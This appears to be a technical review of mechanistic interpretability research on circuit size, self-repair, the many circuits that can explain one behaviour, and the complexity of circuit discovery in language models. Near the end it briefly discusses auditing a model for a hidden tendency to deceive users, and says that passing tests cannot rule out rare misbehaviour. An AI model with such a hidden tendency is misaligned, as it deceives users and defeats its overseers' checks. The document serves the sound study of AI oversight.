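Induction and indirect object identification are simple tasks that small models already do well. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines a harder task in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The prompt labels a dozen sentences with invented words, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of its label. About 90 later heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. Another two dozen heads make the most recent label less likely.

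To test whether the heads they had identified were sufficient, the researchers kept those heads and replaced the outputs of all the others at the last position of the prompt. With 79 heads, Qwen3-4B kept about 60% of its preference for the right label. After they added heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words, 189 heads did better than the intact model. The final circuits contain:

- 189 of 1,152 heads in Qwen3-4B (16%)
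- 122 of 576 in SmolLM3-3B (21%)
- 163 of 672 in Llama-3.2-3B (24%)

These shares are close to the 18% that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, a model about 30 times smaller. Among the head counts, this is the best support for the claim that the share does not fall with size. But the task is different and harder, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of model and task. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of parts in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which suggests a way to hold the task fixed.

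The researchers explain the large number of heads partly by arithmetic. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the preference for the right label (a nat is a unit of log-probability), so a preference of 1.3 nats takes at least seven heads. This accounts for only seven of the 189 heads. If the limit on each head's output were the whole reason, amplifying a few heads should make up for removing the rest. When the researchers removed 17 of the 20 main copying heads and multiplied the output of the other three by four, they recovered about half of the lost preference on one set of labels and much less on another. The 17 removed heads evidently carry information that the three lack.

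Populations like this are hard to detect by testing one head at a time. In a survey of 288 heads in Llama-3.2-3B, no single ablation changed the preference by more than 0.12 nats. Ablating 24 of those heads together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. A search that scores heads separately and discards those with small effects could miss the whole group. If larger models rely more on such groups, these searches will make their circuits look smaller than they are.

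### One method on twelve models

Oskin avoided several of these problems by applying one method to twelve models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The units are again neurons and attention channels. In the table, "direct contributors" are the fewest units that supply 90% of the net contribution to a prediction, and the upstream graph adds the earlier units that feed into them. All counts are medians over each model's confident predictions. Pythia is missing because its layers run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, while Oskin's method assumes they run in sequence.

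| Model | Parameters | Direct contributors | Upstream graph | Heads the graph touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 81 (0.18%) | 984 (2.1%) | 69% |
| OPT | 125M | 31 (0.07%) | 700 (1.5%) | 57% |
| SmolLM2 | 360M | 60 (0.05%) | 3,822 (3.4%) | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 71 (0.05%) | 2,406 (1.7%) | 63% |
| Gemma-3 | 1B | 208 (0.10%) | 3,224 (1.6%) | 99% |
| OLMo-2 | 1B | 76 (0.05%) | 3,483 (2.1%) | 74% |
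| Llama-3.2 | 1B | 101 (0.06%) | 1,831 (1.1%) | 50% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 136 (0.08%) | 4,540 (2.7%) | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 132 (0.04%) | 4,076 (1.4%) | 74% |
| Llama-3.2 | 3B | 162 (0.05%) | 3,726 (1.2%) | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 191 (0.03%) | 8,602 (1.4%) | 62% |
| Mistral | 7B | 330 (0.06%) | 11,114 (1.9%) | 61% |

The number of direct contributors varies by a factor of 10.6 while the number of parameters varies by a factor of 56. The contributors' share should be judged against the number of units, which grows only about 14-fold over this range because each neuron in a wider model has more parameters. Oskin concludes that the share falls with size, from about 0.2% to a few hundredths of a percent. Most of that fall is due to GPT-2. OPT is the same size as GPT-2, but its share is 0.07%, barely above Mistral's 0.06%. A power law fitted to all twelve shares has an exponent of −0.21,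 with a 95% interval from −0.40 to −0.02. Without GPT-2, the exponent is −0.11, and the interval includes zero.

The upstream graph is less encouraging for sparse explanations. Its share of the model has no clear trend, so it grows roughly in proportion to the model, from under 1,000 units to more than 11,000. In Oskin's ablations, removing the whole graph changed the prediction in at least 97% of cases in every model, while removing the same number of random units changed it in at most 7%. The graph is sparse only when counted in single units. The last column counts a head if the graph includes any of its channels, and by that count the graph covers at least half the heads in every model and nearly all of them in Gemma-3.

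By absolute value, the direct contributors alone are 30–46% of the units in eleven of the twelve models and 7% in the other, OPT. OPT is the only one that uses the ReLU, and Oskin found the same reduction in cancellation in a ReLU model he trained himself. The third premise of the argument for dense explanations is that the share of units per concept does not fall. Whether this holds depends on which units are counted and how. The share of direct contributors may fall slightly, but the upstream share stays at 1–3% and the absolute share stays near a third.

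The smallest sets of units that reproduce an answer shrink as models grow. When all other units at the position of the prediction are set to zero, the median set has 16 units in OPT, six in GPT-2, and two in both 7B models. However, the search for these sets failed on 28 of 60 predictions in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 of 60 in Mistral. If those predictions require the most units, the medians for the 7B models are too low. The test also seems to get easier as models grow. In the 7B models, the two largest direct contributors alone give the right answer about a fifth of the time, while GPT-2's six largest do so 1% of the time.

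### Why the measurements disagree

| Study | Models | Unit | Standard | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Heads and feed-forward blocks | Recovers 80% of performance | Rises with size (r = 0.6 to 0.9) |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Connections | Each removal must matter by more than a threshold | About 440 to 3,500 |
| Xu | Five models, 124M to 7B | Heads | Attends to the copied token 50 times as much as chance | 3 to 11, no trend |
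| Venkatesh | Pythia, 1.4B and 6.9B | Heads | Removal destroys 80% of induction | 22 and 28 |
| Venkatesh | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Heads, probably in groups | Removal destroys 80% of induction | 2, 6 and 6 |
| He and colleagues | Ten runs of one model | Heads | Transfers the answer 90% of the time | 1 to at least 3 |
| Gao and Gao | Three models, 3B to 4B | Heads | Keeps the full preference for the right label | 122 to 189 |
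| Oskin, direct | Twelve models, 124M to 7B | Neurons and channels | 90% of the net contribution | 31 to 330, rises with size |
| Oskin, upstream | The same twelve | Neurons and channels | 90% of each unit's net input | 700 to 11,114, rises with size |
| Oskin, sufficient | The same twelve | Neurons and channels | Keeps the top answer | 2 to 16, falls with size |

Some of the disagreement between the rows comes from differences in what each standard requires. Circuit size grows most clearly when the explanation must account for a fixed fraction of everything that contributes, as in Oskin's first two counts. It stays small or even falls when the explanation only has to contain enough to produce the answer. Both results can hold for the same model, because as it grows, more units may contribute a little to each prediction while a handful remain enough to decide between the top two tokens. Supporters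 of the argument for dense explanations must therefore show that the extra contributors are necessary before using growth in the first kind of count as evidence.

The rest of the disagreement comes from differences in units and tasks. A circuit of 3 heads and a circuit of 3,500 connections can describe the same copying behaviour, because the second count includes the links to and from every feed-forward block and every minor head. The only row with more than a hundred heads is also the only one about learning a new rule from the prompt.

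### Extrapolating to a hundred billion parameters

Oskin warns that the twelve models do not support a curve. Fitting one anyway shows how much they leave open. The direct contributors follow approximately

n = 111 × P^0.41

where n is the number of units and P is the number of parameters in billions. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.23 to 0.60, and the fit explains 72% of the variation in log n. From 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, the formula gives a threefold rise, to about 750 units. The 95% range for a single new model of that size is 230 to 2,400.

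A cruder method uses only the overall ranges, 10.6-fold in units and 56-fold in parameters. It gives an exponent of 0.59 and nearly a fivefold rise, but it pairs the lowest count among the small models with the highest among the large ones. Using GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B as end points gives an exponent of 0.21. Leaving OPT out of the full fit lowers the exponent to 0.35 and the estimate to about 590 units. Comparisons within one family, where the models have more in common, agree fairly well with the full fit, with exponents of about 0.37 for the three Qwen2.5 models and 0.43 for the two Llama-3.2 models.

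For a model the size of GPT-3, the formula gives about 950 direct contributors, or 0.016% of its roughly 5.9 million neurons and channels. If the upstream graph's share of these units stayed within the measured range of 1.1–3.4%, the graph would contain 66,000 to 200,000 units for a single prediction, far too many for a person to read.

These figures are unreliable. The fit extends to models 14 times the size of the largest measured. Only two models of that largest size were measured, and their counts differ by a factor of 1.7. At 1 billion parameters, Gemma-3 has 2.7 times as many direct contributors as OLMo-2. When Oskin retrained his own GPT-2-sized model with different random starts, the count ranged from 45 to 107, excluding one run distorted by a few large constants. Chance alone can therefore produce a difference almost as large as the whole predicted rise from 7 billion to 100 billion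 parameters.

The predictions being explained also change with model size. A larger model is confident about more of the text, including words that a small model could not have predicted. Its median may therefore mix easy predictions, which need fewer units as confidence rises, with hard ones that need more. None of the twelve models can do the long reasoning that people use today's largest models for, so their counts don't show how many units such reasoning would need.

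For a mixture of experts, it is also unclear which parameter count the formula should use. For gpt-oss-120b, the total count gives 800 direct contributors and the active count gives 220. All twelve of Oskin's models use every parameter for every token, so the fit doesn't show which count is right.

Two older studies worked with models larger than 7 billion parameters. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit methods to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. According to Venkatesh, the standard techniques carried over, but the researchers only partly understood what the parts they found did. In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which uses optimisation to choose which connections to keep, and applied it to a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. Circuits with less than 0.04% of the connections matched the full model on their task. That share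 is much smaller than the one Bayat Makou and colleagues found in Pythia, as one would expect if the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of heads. GPT-3 has 24 times as many heads as Pythia-1.4B and roughly 46 million possible connections, so a circuit with 0.04% of them would still have about 18,000.

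## What a small sufficient circuit leaves out

The Code Llama circuit matched the full model using less than 0.04% of the model's connections, which shows that those connections are enough for the task. But the model may have other ways of doing the task, the connections may also serve other tasks, and they may not be enough for other kinds of sentences. A sufficient circuit can be small because the test for sufficiency doesn't cover these other parts of the explanation.

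### Spare parts and self-repair

When a researcher ablates one part of a language model, later parts often compensate by changing their output, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward layers, which usually lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that their backup heads came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

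A made-up example, adapted from a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, shows how self-repair affects the size of an explanation. Three units, A, B and C, have outputs that sum to the model's answer, and the right answer on a certain input is 1. On that input, A outputs 1, B outputs 1 only if A outputs 0, and C outputs 1 only if A and B both output 0.

| Units ablated | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
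| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | – | – | – | 0 |

Any of the three units gives the right answer alone, so the smallest sufficient set has one unit, but the complete account includes all three. Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires a circuit and the full model to respond alike when the same units are ablated from both, and every smaller set fails it. For example, ablating A reduces the output of the circuit {A} to 0 but leaves the full model's output at 1.

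A search that removes one unit at a time can also choose the wrong unit. For example, unit A might normally do a task, with B as its backup and C as B's backup. The search can remove A and then B without changing the output, which leaves {C}. This circuit is minimal by even the strictest definition, but C is inactive whenever the model runs normally. Naming A is enough to describe a normal run, but predicting what happens when someone edits or disables A requires all three units.

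Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair.

Possibly 30% of the recovery after a head is removed involves no backup unit. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation divides by the stream's size, so the remaining logits grow. If the right token's logit is 10 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowers the logit by only about 0.3. An explanation can cover this part by mentioning the normalisation once. Another part of the recovery comes from small sets of neurons that differ from prompt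 to prompt, so a complete list for a task would have to collect them over many prompts.

Parts of a model also counteract one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The cosine between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, so the second cancels about a fifth of the first if they are equally long. When the researchers changed the strength of the earlier layer's contribution, the later layer's correction changed too. A circuit that includes a unit but omits the correction that follows it can therefore misrepresent what the unit contributes. GPT-2, the source of many of the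 best-known circuits, does not show this effect.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Backups are one reason a behaviour can have several sufficient circuits. In a small enough network, researchers can try every circuit and count those that work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute exclusive or. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly, and each could be read as a combination of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. When they increased the width from two to five neurons per layer, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

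That trend suggests an enormous number of explanations in a model with 10^11 parameters. But Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network to compute up to four functions at once. They had expected this because such a network must use its neurons more efficiently. A language model must compute far more than four logic gates, so a trend found in networks that use little of their capacity may not apply to it.

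Language models have many sufficient circuits for at least some tasks. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that identify indirect objects, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits gave the right name every time. They have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes. In a series of 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all 20. Each circuit was sparse, with an average of 929 connections, or just under 3% of the model's total, but 7,382 connections, or about 23% of the total, appeared in at least one.

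Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of possible circuits. The score for an answer is roughly a sum of many contributions, and different subsets can have nearly the same sum. Forty contributions have about 138 billion subsets of 20, so near-matches are unavoidable. A near-match is enough if the right answer leads by some margin. Larger models have more subsets, so by this argument they should have more sufficient circuits.

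The argument does not show that the model uses all these circuits. Chen and colleagues believe that the circuits, unlike backups, are active when the model runs normally, but their smallest circuit gives a reason to doubt this. It has three connections: from the input to the first feed-forward block, from that block to a head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit produces the right name 86.7% of the time, yet its head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to make the right answer less likely.

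The likely explanation is that the circuit cuts the head off from the inputs that normally direct its attention, so the head attends to all words equally and lowers the score of every name it reads. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. The intact model has better methods. Removing any one of the three connections from it left accuracy at 99.8% or more, even though one cut is enough to break the chain. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, so the connections matter to the intact model, but the chain alone cannot explain how.

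Bayat Makou and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from the copying task, that the circuits they found are different samples of one mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of five Pythia models and five mixes of rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for the same mix, compared with 68–73% in Pythia-70M. But each circuit worked about as well on the sentences used to find another circuit as on those used to find it. In every model larger than Pythia-70M, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five mixes recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. On this interpretation, comparing lists of connections can exaggerate how many different algorithms a model has.

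They also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide missing parts. The test keeps all outgoing connections of any head or block that has at least one connection in the circuit, including connections that the explanation did not list. When the circuit consisted of the connections shared by all five mixes in Pythia-1.4B, adding these unlisted connections raised accuracy from about 12% to about 97%.

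Single predictions also have alternative explanations. Oskin ran the search for sufficient sets from two different starting points in the GPT-2-sized model. About half of the resulting pairs of sets shared at least half their units, but a fifth shared none. The median set had six units.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a related question about sets of neurons that *change* an answer. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The smallest subset that changed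 the answer had one to eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

Such pairs existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model was unsure of its answer, but in 4 of 13 where it was confident. Part of the difference is arithmetic. If changing a confident answer takes seven of the 12 neurons, the group cannot contain a second, separate set of seven. The difference might also suggest that confident predictions have more definite explanations, but Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

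### Parts that serve every task

A circuit may consist of parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they found the 10% of units with the highest estimated influence. The task's circuit consisted of the units that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then measured how much the model's accuracy on a task fell when they ablated that task's circuit, and compared this with the drop when they ablated another task's circuit.

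In the table, each cell gives two figures because they used two methods of estimating influence.

| Unit | Extra accuracy lost when the ablated circuit is the task's own | Median share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 89% or 78% |
| Neurons | 29.4 or 26.8 points | 3.9% or 4.5% |

Circuits made of heads and blocks are stable from example to example, but little in them is specific to the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of which were whole feed-forward blocks. The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped by 23%, while circuits found by one of those methods for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

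Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but they leave out most of what any one example uses. In a model with 300,000 neurons, the method would list 30,000 for each example, and only about 1,200 of those would be in the task's circuit. Many of the others are probably noise, because the method lists 30,000 neurons whether or not that many matter. But the overlap was far lower than for heads and blocks at every list size Li and Subramani tried, from 1% to 30% of the units. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of learned features were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

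A list of neurons for a task may be short because it keeps only what many examples have in common. How much this matters depends on the task. Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons for verb agreement also worked on sentences that weren't used to choose them, but those sentences followed the same few patterns. By contrast, the neurons that help answer one science question may do little to help answer the next.

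Even a group of neurons that seems specific can turn out to be generic. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B by their effect on questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right city by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero did almost nothing. This is the usual evidence for a circuit, but replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about *other* capitals also did almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city. An explanation of the answer "Paris" has to include that signal, but most of what is specific to Paris must be outside these 12 neurons.

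### What template sentences hold fixed

Sentences built from templates fix almost everything except which of two answers is right, so the indirect-object circuit, like the neurons for verb agreement, explains only the choice between those two answers. The logit difference cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as evidence that a name should come next. Explaining why the model predicts a name instead of "the" or "him" may require many parts that the circuit leaves out.

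Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. With one search method, the name-choosing circuits averaged 320 connections and the probability-matching circuits averaged 499 on the same sentences. The probability-matching circuits were also more alike, since the two most different overlapped by 34%, compared with 6% for the name-choosing circuits. This may partly explain why Bayat Makou and colleagues, who also required circuits to match all the probabilities, found a common core.

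Narrowing the task can make sparse circuits easier to find. When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using any of the three connections in their smallest circuit, it no longer found a circuit for the whole task. After they split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, the search found sparse circuits for each group.

Open-ended behaviour, such as giving medical advice or writing a program, has no single pair of answers to compare and no set of prompts that differ in only one respect. An answer of 500 tokens is also 500 predictions, each of which may depend on different units. In Oskin's model, each prediction depended on few units, but most units contributed to some prediction. The number of units behind one long answer would fall between those two counts. Its explanation could be far larger than any template circuit, but this is a deduction from how the tests work,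 since the circuit studies described here measured single predictions or narrow tasks.

A circuit may also fail on unusual inputs. A 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the indirect-object circuit can fail systematically even on harmless inputs. If a circuit can fail on inputs close to the ones researchers used to find it, there is little reason to trust it on inputs designed to defeat a model's safety training.

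The hardest claim to support is that a model *never* does something. Finding one route from the input to the output is enough to explain why a model did something once, but showing that it never does it requires ruling out every route on every input. In the three-unit example, naming A explains why the total was 1, but guaranteeing that the total stays at 0 means checking A, B and C. An explanation that supports such a guarantee has to cover every unit that could produce the behaviour, including units that were inactive in every test.

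Testing more inputs does not remove this difficulty. If a model shows no bad behaviour on 100,000 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that receives a billion such inputs a day could misbehave about 30,000 times a day.

### Can a short account explain a large model?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the search for small mechanisms altogether. They write that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. They think complex systems do not compress into explanations short enough for a person to follow.

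Adler and Shavit's counting argument gives reason to doubt that an explanation of a whole model can stay small, at least if the model computes nearly as many features as its parameters allow. Running some complex systems may even be the quickest way to find out what they will do.

Interpretability research seems to have provided some insight. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to correctly predict a failure that nobody had looked for, and Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's answer in a predicted way by altering features from their Dallas graph. Both results concern narrow behaviours, and one of the models was very small, but a mistaken explanation would be unlikely to produce either result.

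A common reply to the general argument is to stop seeking a single complete account. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent, since they describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Chen and colleagues likewise say that circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant, even though each is only one of many for its task.

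Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction in March 2025, when it announced that it was giving interpretability work a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this as a sign of trouble. Later that year, its interpretability team set out the more pragmatic aim of seeking partial understanding that helps with specific safety problems, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

The two sides mostly defend different claims. Hendrycks and Hiscott deny that a short account can cover what a large model does in general. The pragmatists claim that a short account can be good enough for a stated purpose, such as finding out why a model gave a particular wrong answer. Both claims can be true, because a single answer may depend on only a small part of what the model does.

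A partial explanation is not enough when its purpose concerns everything the model might do. It can help an auditor find a hidden tendency to deceive users, even if the model has other mechanisms that the auditor missed. But to certify that the model has no such tendency, the auditor has to account for those mechanisms too.

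## Why checks on small models may not carry over

An auditor who needs such a guarantee for a model with 10^11 parameters can rely on results from smaller models or run the checks on the large model itself. Even a flawless result about a small model may be weak evidence about a large one, and a well-defined check may still take more computation on the large model than anyone has available.

### What an inference from a small model assumes

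Suppose someone argues that a large model identifies indirect objects with a small circuit because GPT-2 small does. The argument assumes that the two models have four things in common:

- the task they can do;
- the algorithm they use for it;
- the architecture, at least where it affects the circuit;
- the kind of training they went through.

Researchers can test the first assumption by giving both models the same prompts, but matching answers do not establish the second. He and colleagues constructed an exact counterexample from two tiny networks. In one, four noisy units feed back into one another, and in the other, each unit copies the one before it. When researchers set the input and read the output two steps later, both networks give each output with the same probability, so no number of such tests can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit can distinguish them with odds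 of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Researchers therefore have to look inside a large model to learn which algorithm it uses.

For a few simple tasks, models of different sizes have used the same algorithm, up to about 8 billion parameters. Gao and Gao, for example, found the same kinds of parts for learning labels in Qwen3 models of several sizes. But models that share an algorithm can still differ in how many parts it takes. In Qwen2.5 models, He and colleagues certified circuits for recalling a country's capital that have two heads at 1.5 billion parameters and three at 3 billion. The 0.5-billion-parameter model also takes three heads, and all three models are at least 99.9% accurate. The count can also change within one model. During one training run of Pythia-160M, the smallest set of parts they found changed size twelve times between checkpoints while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

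The other two assumptions often fail, but they are easier to check because developers often publish a model's design and training method. GPT-2 has no experts, its attention heads don't share keys and values, and its layers don't undo one another's effects as Llama 3's do. Today's large models also go through later stages of training that GPT-2 and Pythia didn't, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

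The first assumption fails for abilities that small models lack, because a model that cannot do a task has no circuit to measure and no algorithm to compare. If the new ability combines steps that small models can do, such as copying a name and looking up a fact, researchers can still study those steps in small models, but not how many steps the large model takes or how it connects them.

The evidence from small models is also biased towards small counts. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so a behaviour that takes 1,000 heads can't appear among its circuits, however common such behaviours are in large models. The bias affects counts more than shares. A circuit of 1,000 heads would be 11% of the heads in GPT-3, less than the 18% of heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues found were used for identifying indirect objects.

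Results can weaken from one model to another even when the two are similar in size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies statistical tests to six published circuits to check whether each one preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal. Circuits written into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in Transformer models met the criteria to varying degrees.

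Researchers can use small models to find possible explanations of a large model, but they have to test those explanations on the large model to confirm them.

### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Ablation works on a model of any size, as long as the researcher has its parameters, and each experiment takes only a run or two of the model. But some claims require an enormous number of experiments to check. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, helps identify them.

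*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies explanations made of a model's inputs rather than its internal parts. It defines a sufficient reason for a decision as a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. In the paper's example, having more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points is a sufficient reason for a journal's classifier to reject a submission.

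Suppose a classifier has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and someone claims that the values of ten of them are enough to guarantee its decision. The other 90 can take about 10^27 combinations. One combination that changes the decision refutes the claim, but confirming it requires showing that none does. Barceló and colleagues prove that this checking problem is coNP-complete for neural networks, so an efficient method that works for every network would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable.

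Finding out whether any reason with at most ten inputs exists is harder still. There are 17 trillion ways to choose ten inputs out of 100, and each choice would need its own check. The existence problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is strictly larger than NP. Both problems are easy for a linear model, because one can rank the inputs by importance and keep the top few. For a decision tree, which people usually consider interpretable, checking a reason is easy, but finding the smallest one is still NP-complete.

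Neural networks are hard in this sense because they can imitate any logical formula. A single neuron can act as an AND, OR or NOT gate, and a few layers are enough to encode very hard puzzles. Greater depth can make the problem harder. Barceló and colleagues show, under an assumption common in complexity theory, that the related problem of finding the fewest input changes that flip a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

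In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied this kind of analysis to circuits. In a talk on the work, Adolfi and colleagues describe the "circuit hypothesis" that networks might implement their capabilities through small circuits. The paper proves that many versions of the search for such circuits are intractable in the worst case, and that finding an approximately smallest circuit is often intractable too.

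### If the explanation is known to be small

Knowing in advance that some circuit has at most k units helps because a search can ignore everything larger, but how much it helps depends on the problem. Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two problems about networks of points joined by lines. The first is to find k points that together touch every line. This takes about 2^k steps multiplied by the size of the network, so for small k it stays practical even in a huge network. The second is to find k points that are all connected to one another. Every known method for this has k in the exponent of the network's size, so the work grows roughly as n^k for n points.

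For k = 10 and n = 9,216, the number of heads in GPT-3, the first formula gives about 9 million steps, while there are about 10^33 ways to choose ten heads. Adolfi and colleagues found that many circuit problems are of the harder kind and stay intractable even when certain features of the model or the circuit are small. Knowing that the circuit is small therefore makes the search practical for two or three units, but not in general for ten.

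Less demanding questions can take far fewer checks to answer. Quasi-minimality, the weakest of the four grades of minimality, requires only that at least one unit in the circuit be indispensable. Once the units are put in order, a binary search can find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues, who extend this procedure from Adolfi and colleagues, note that the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so 14 checks would be enough for 9,216 heads. Finding a circuit from which no single head can be removed may take on the order of n² checks for n heads, or about 85 million for the same model.

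These hardness results show that, in the worst case and assuming the usual conjectures, no efficient method works for *every* network. The proofs use networks built to encode hard puzzles, and a network trained on text may have structure that makes the problem easier. Barceló and colleagues recommend looking for the properties that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice. One step in Hadad and colleagues' method is an NP-complete problem that modern solvers often handle quickly. But the theory doesn't guarantee that a model with 10^11 parameters has such helpful structure, so researchers have to find it and show that it holds.

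### Networks small enough for a proof

Hadad and colleagues proved their circuits correct over whole neighbourhoods of images, in networks with between 8 and 72 units. Their network for handwritten digits has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters, about ten million times fewer than a hundred billion. Producing one proved circuit took between three minutes and an hour and a half on average, depending on the network and the type of guarantee. The verifier had a 45-second limit per query and sometimes returned no answer.

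The proved circuits also grew as the guarantee covered more inputs. The average circuit had 14.5 of the 31 neurons with a neighbourhood of 0.005 around each digit image, and 28.8 (93%) with a neighbourhood ten times as wide. Circuits that only had to match the network on the sampled images stayed at about 12.6 neurons throughout. Part of the growth may come from the verifier, because a search can remove a neuron only after a successful proof. Even so, the size of the network's explanation depended on the standard it had to meet.

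*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) reports a similar gap for inputs, without any uncertainty from the verifier. A fixed digit classifier reads 16 blocks of an image, each of which can take four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce all its decisions. Reproducing its decisions on all 4.3 billion possible combinations takes 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found a pair of inputs that get different predictions but look identical without that block. Simas didn't have to check every combination individually, because the classifier is a decision tree and its branches divide the inputs into a manageable number of groups, which a transformer's structure doesn't do.

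Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a more modest guarantee, which lets them work with larger models. They run an ordinary circuit search on 1,000 random subsamples of the example sentences and keep only the units it selects consistently. They then guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the circuit would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to a certain number of examples. Because they reuse most of the computation, this takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

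The largest language model Anani and colleagues tested is GPT-2 small. When the task was to identify indirect objects, the certified circuit reached full accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, compared with 30% for the ordinary search. On a different distribution of prompts, the certified circuit needed 48.7% of the connections to reach its best accuracy. The method guarantees only that a circuit is stable, so the circuit may still be unfaithful on other prompts or larger than necessary. The researchers expect the method to extend to larger language models but have not tested it on them.

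### How small errors lengthen a proof

Gross and colleagues gave their transformers only four numbers at a time because that was the longest input for which a brute-force proof was feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token prompts, so a proof about a language model has to use an explanation to reduce the number of cases. Gross and colleagues' explanation carried over well between training runs. They worked it out on one model, and their 95% guarantee is an average over 151 models with different random starts.

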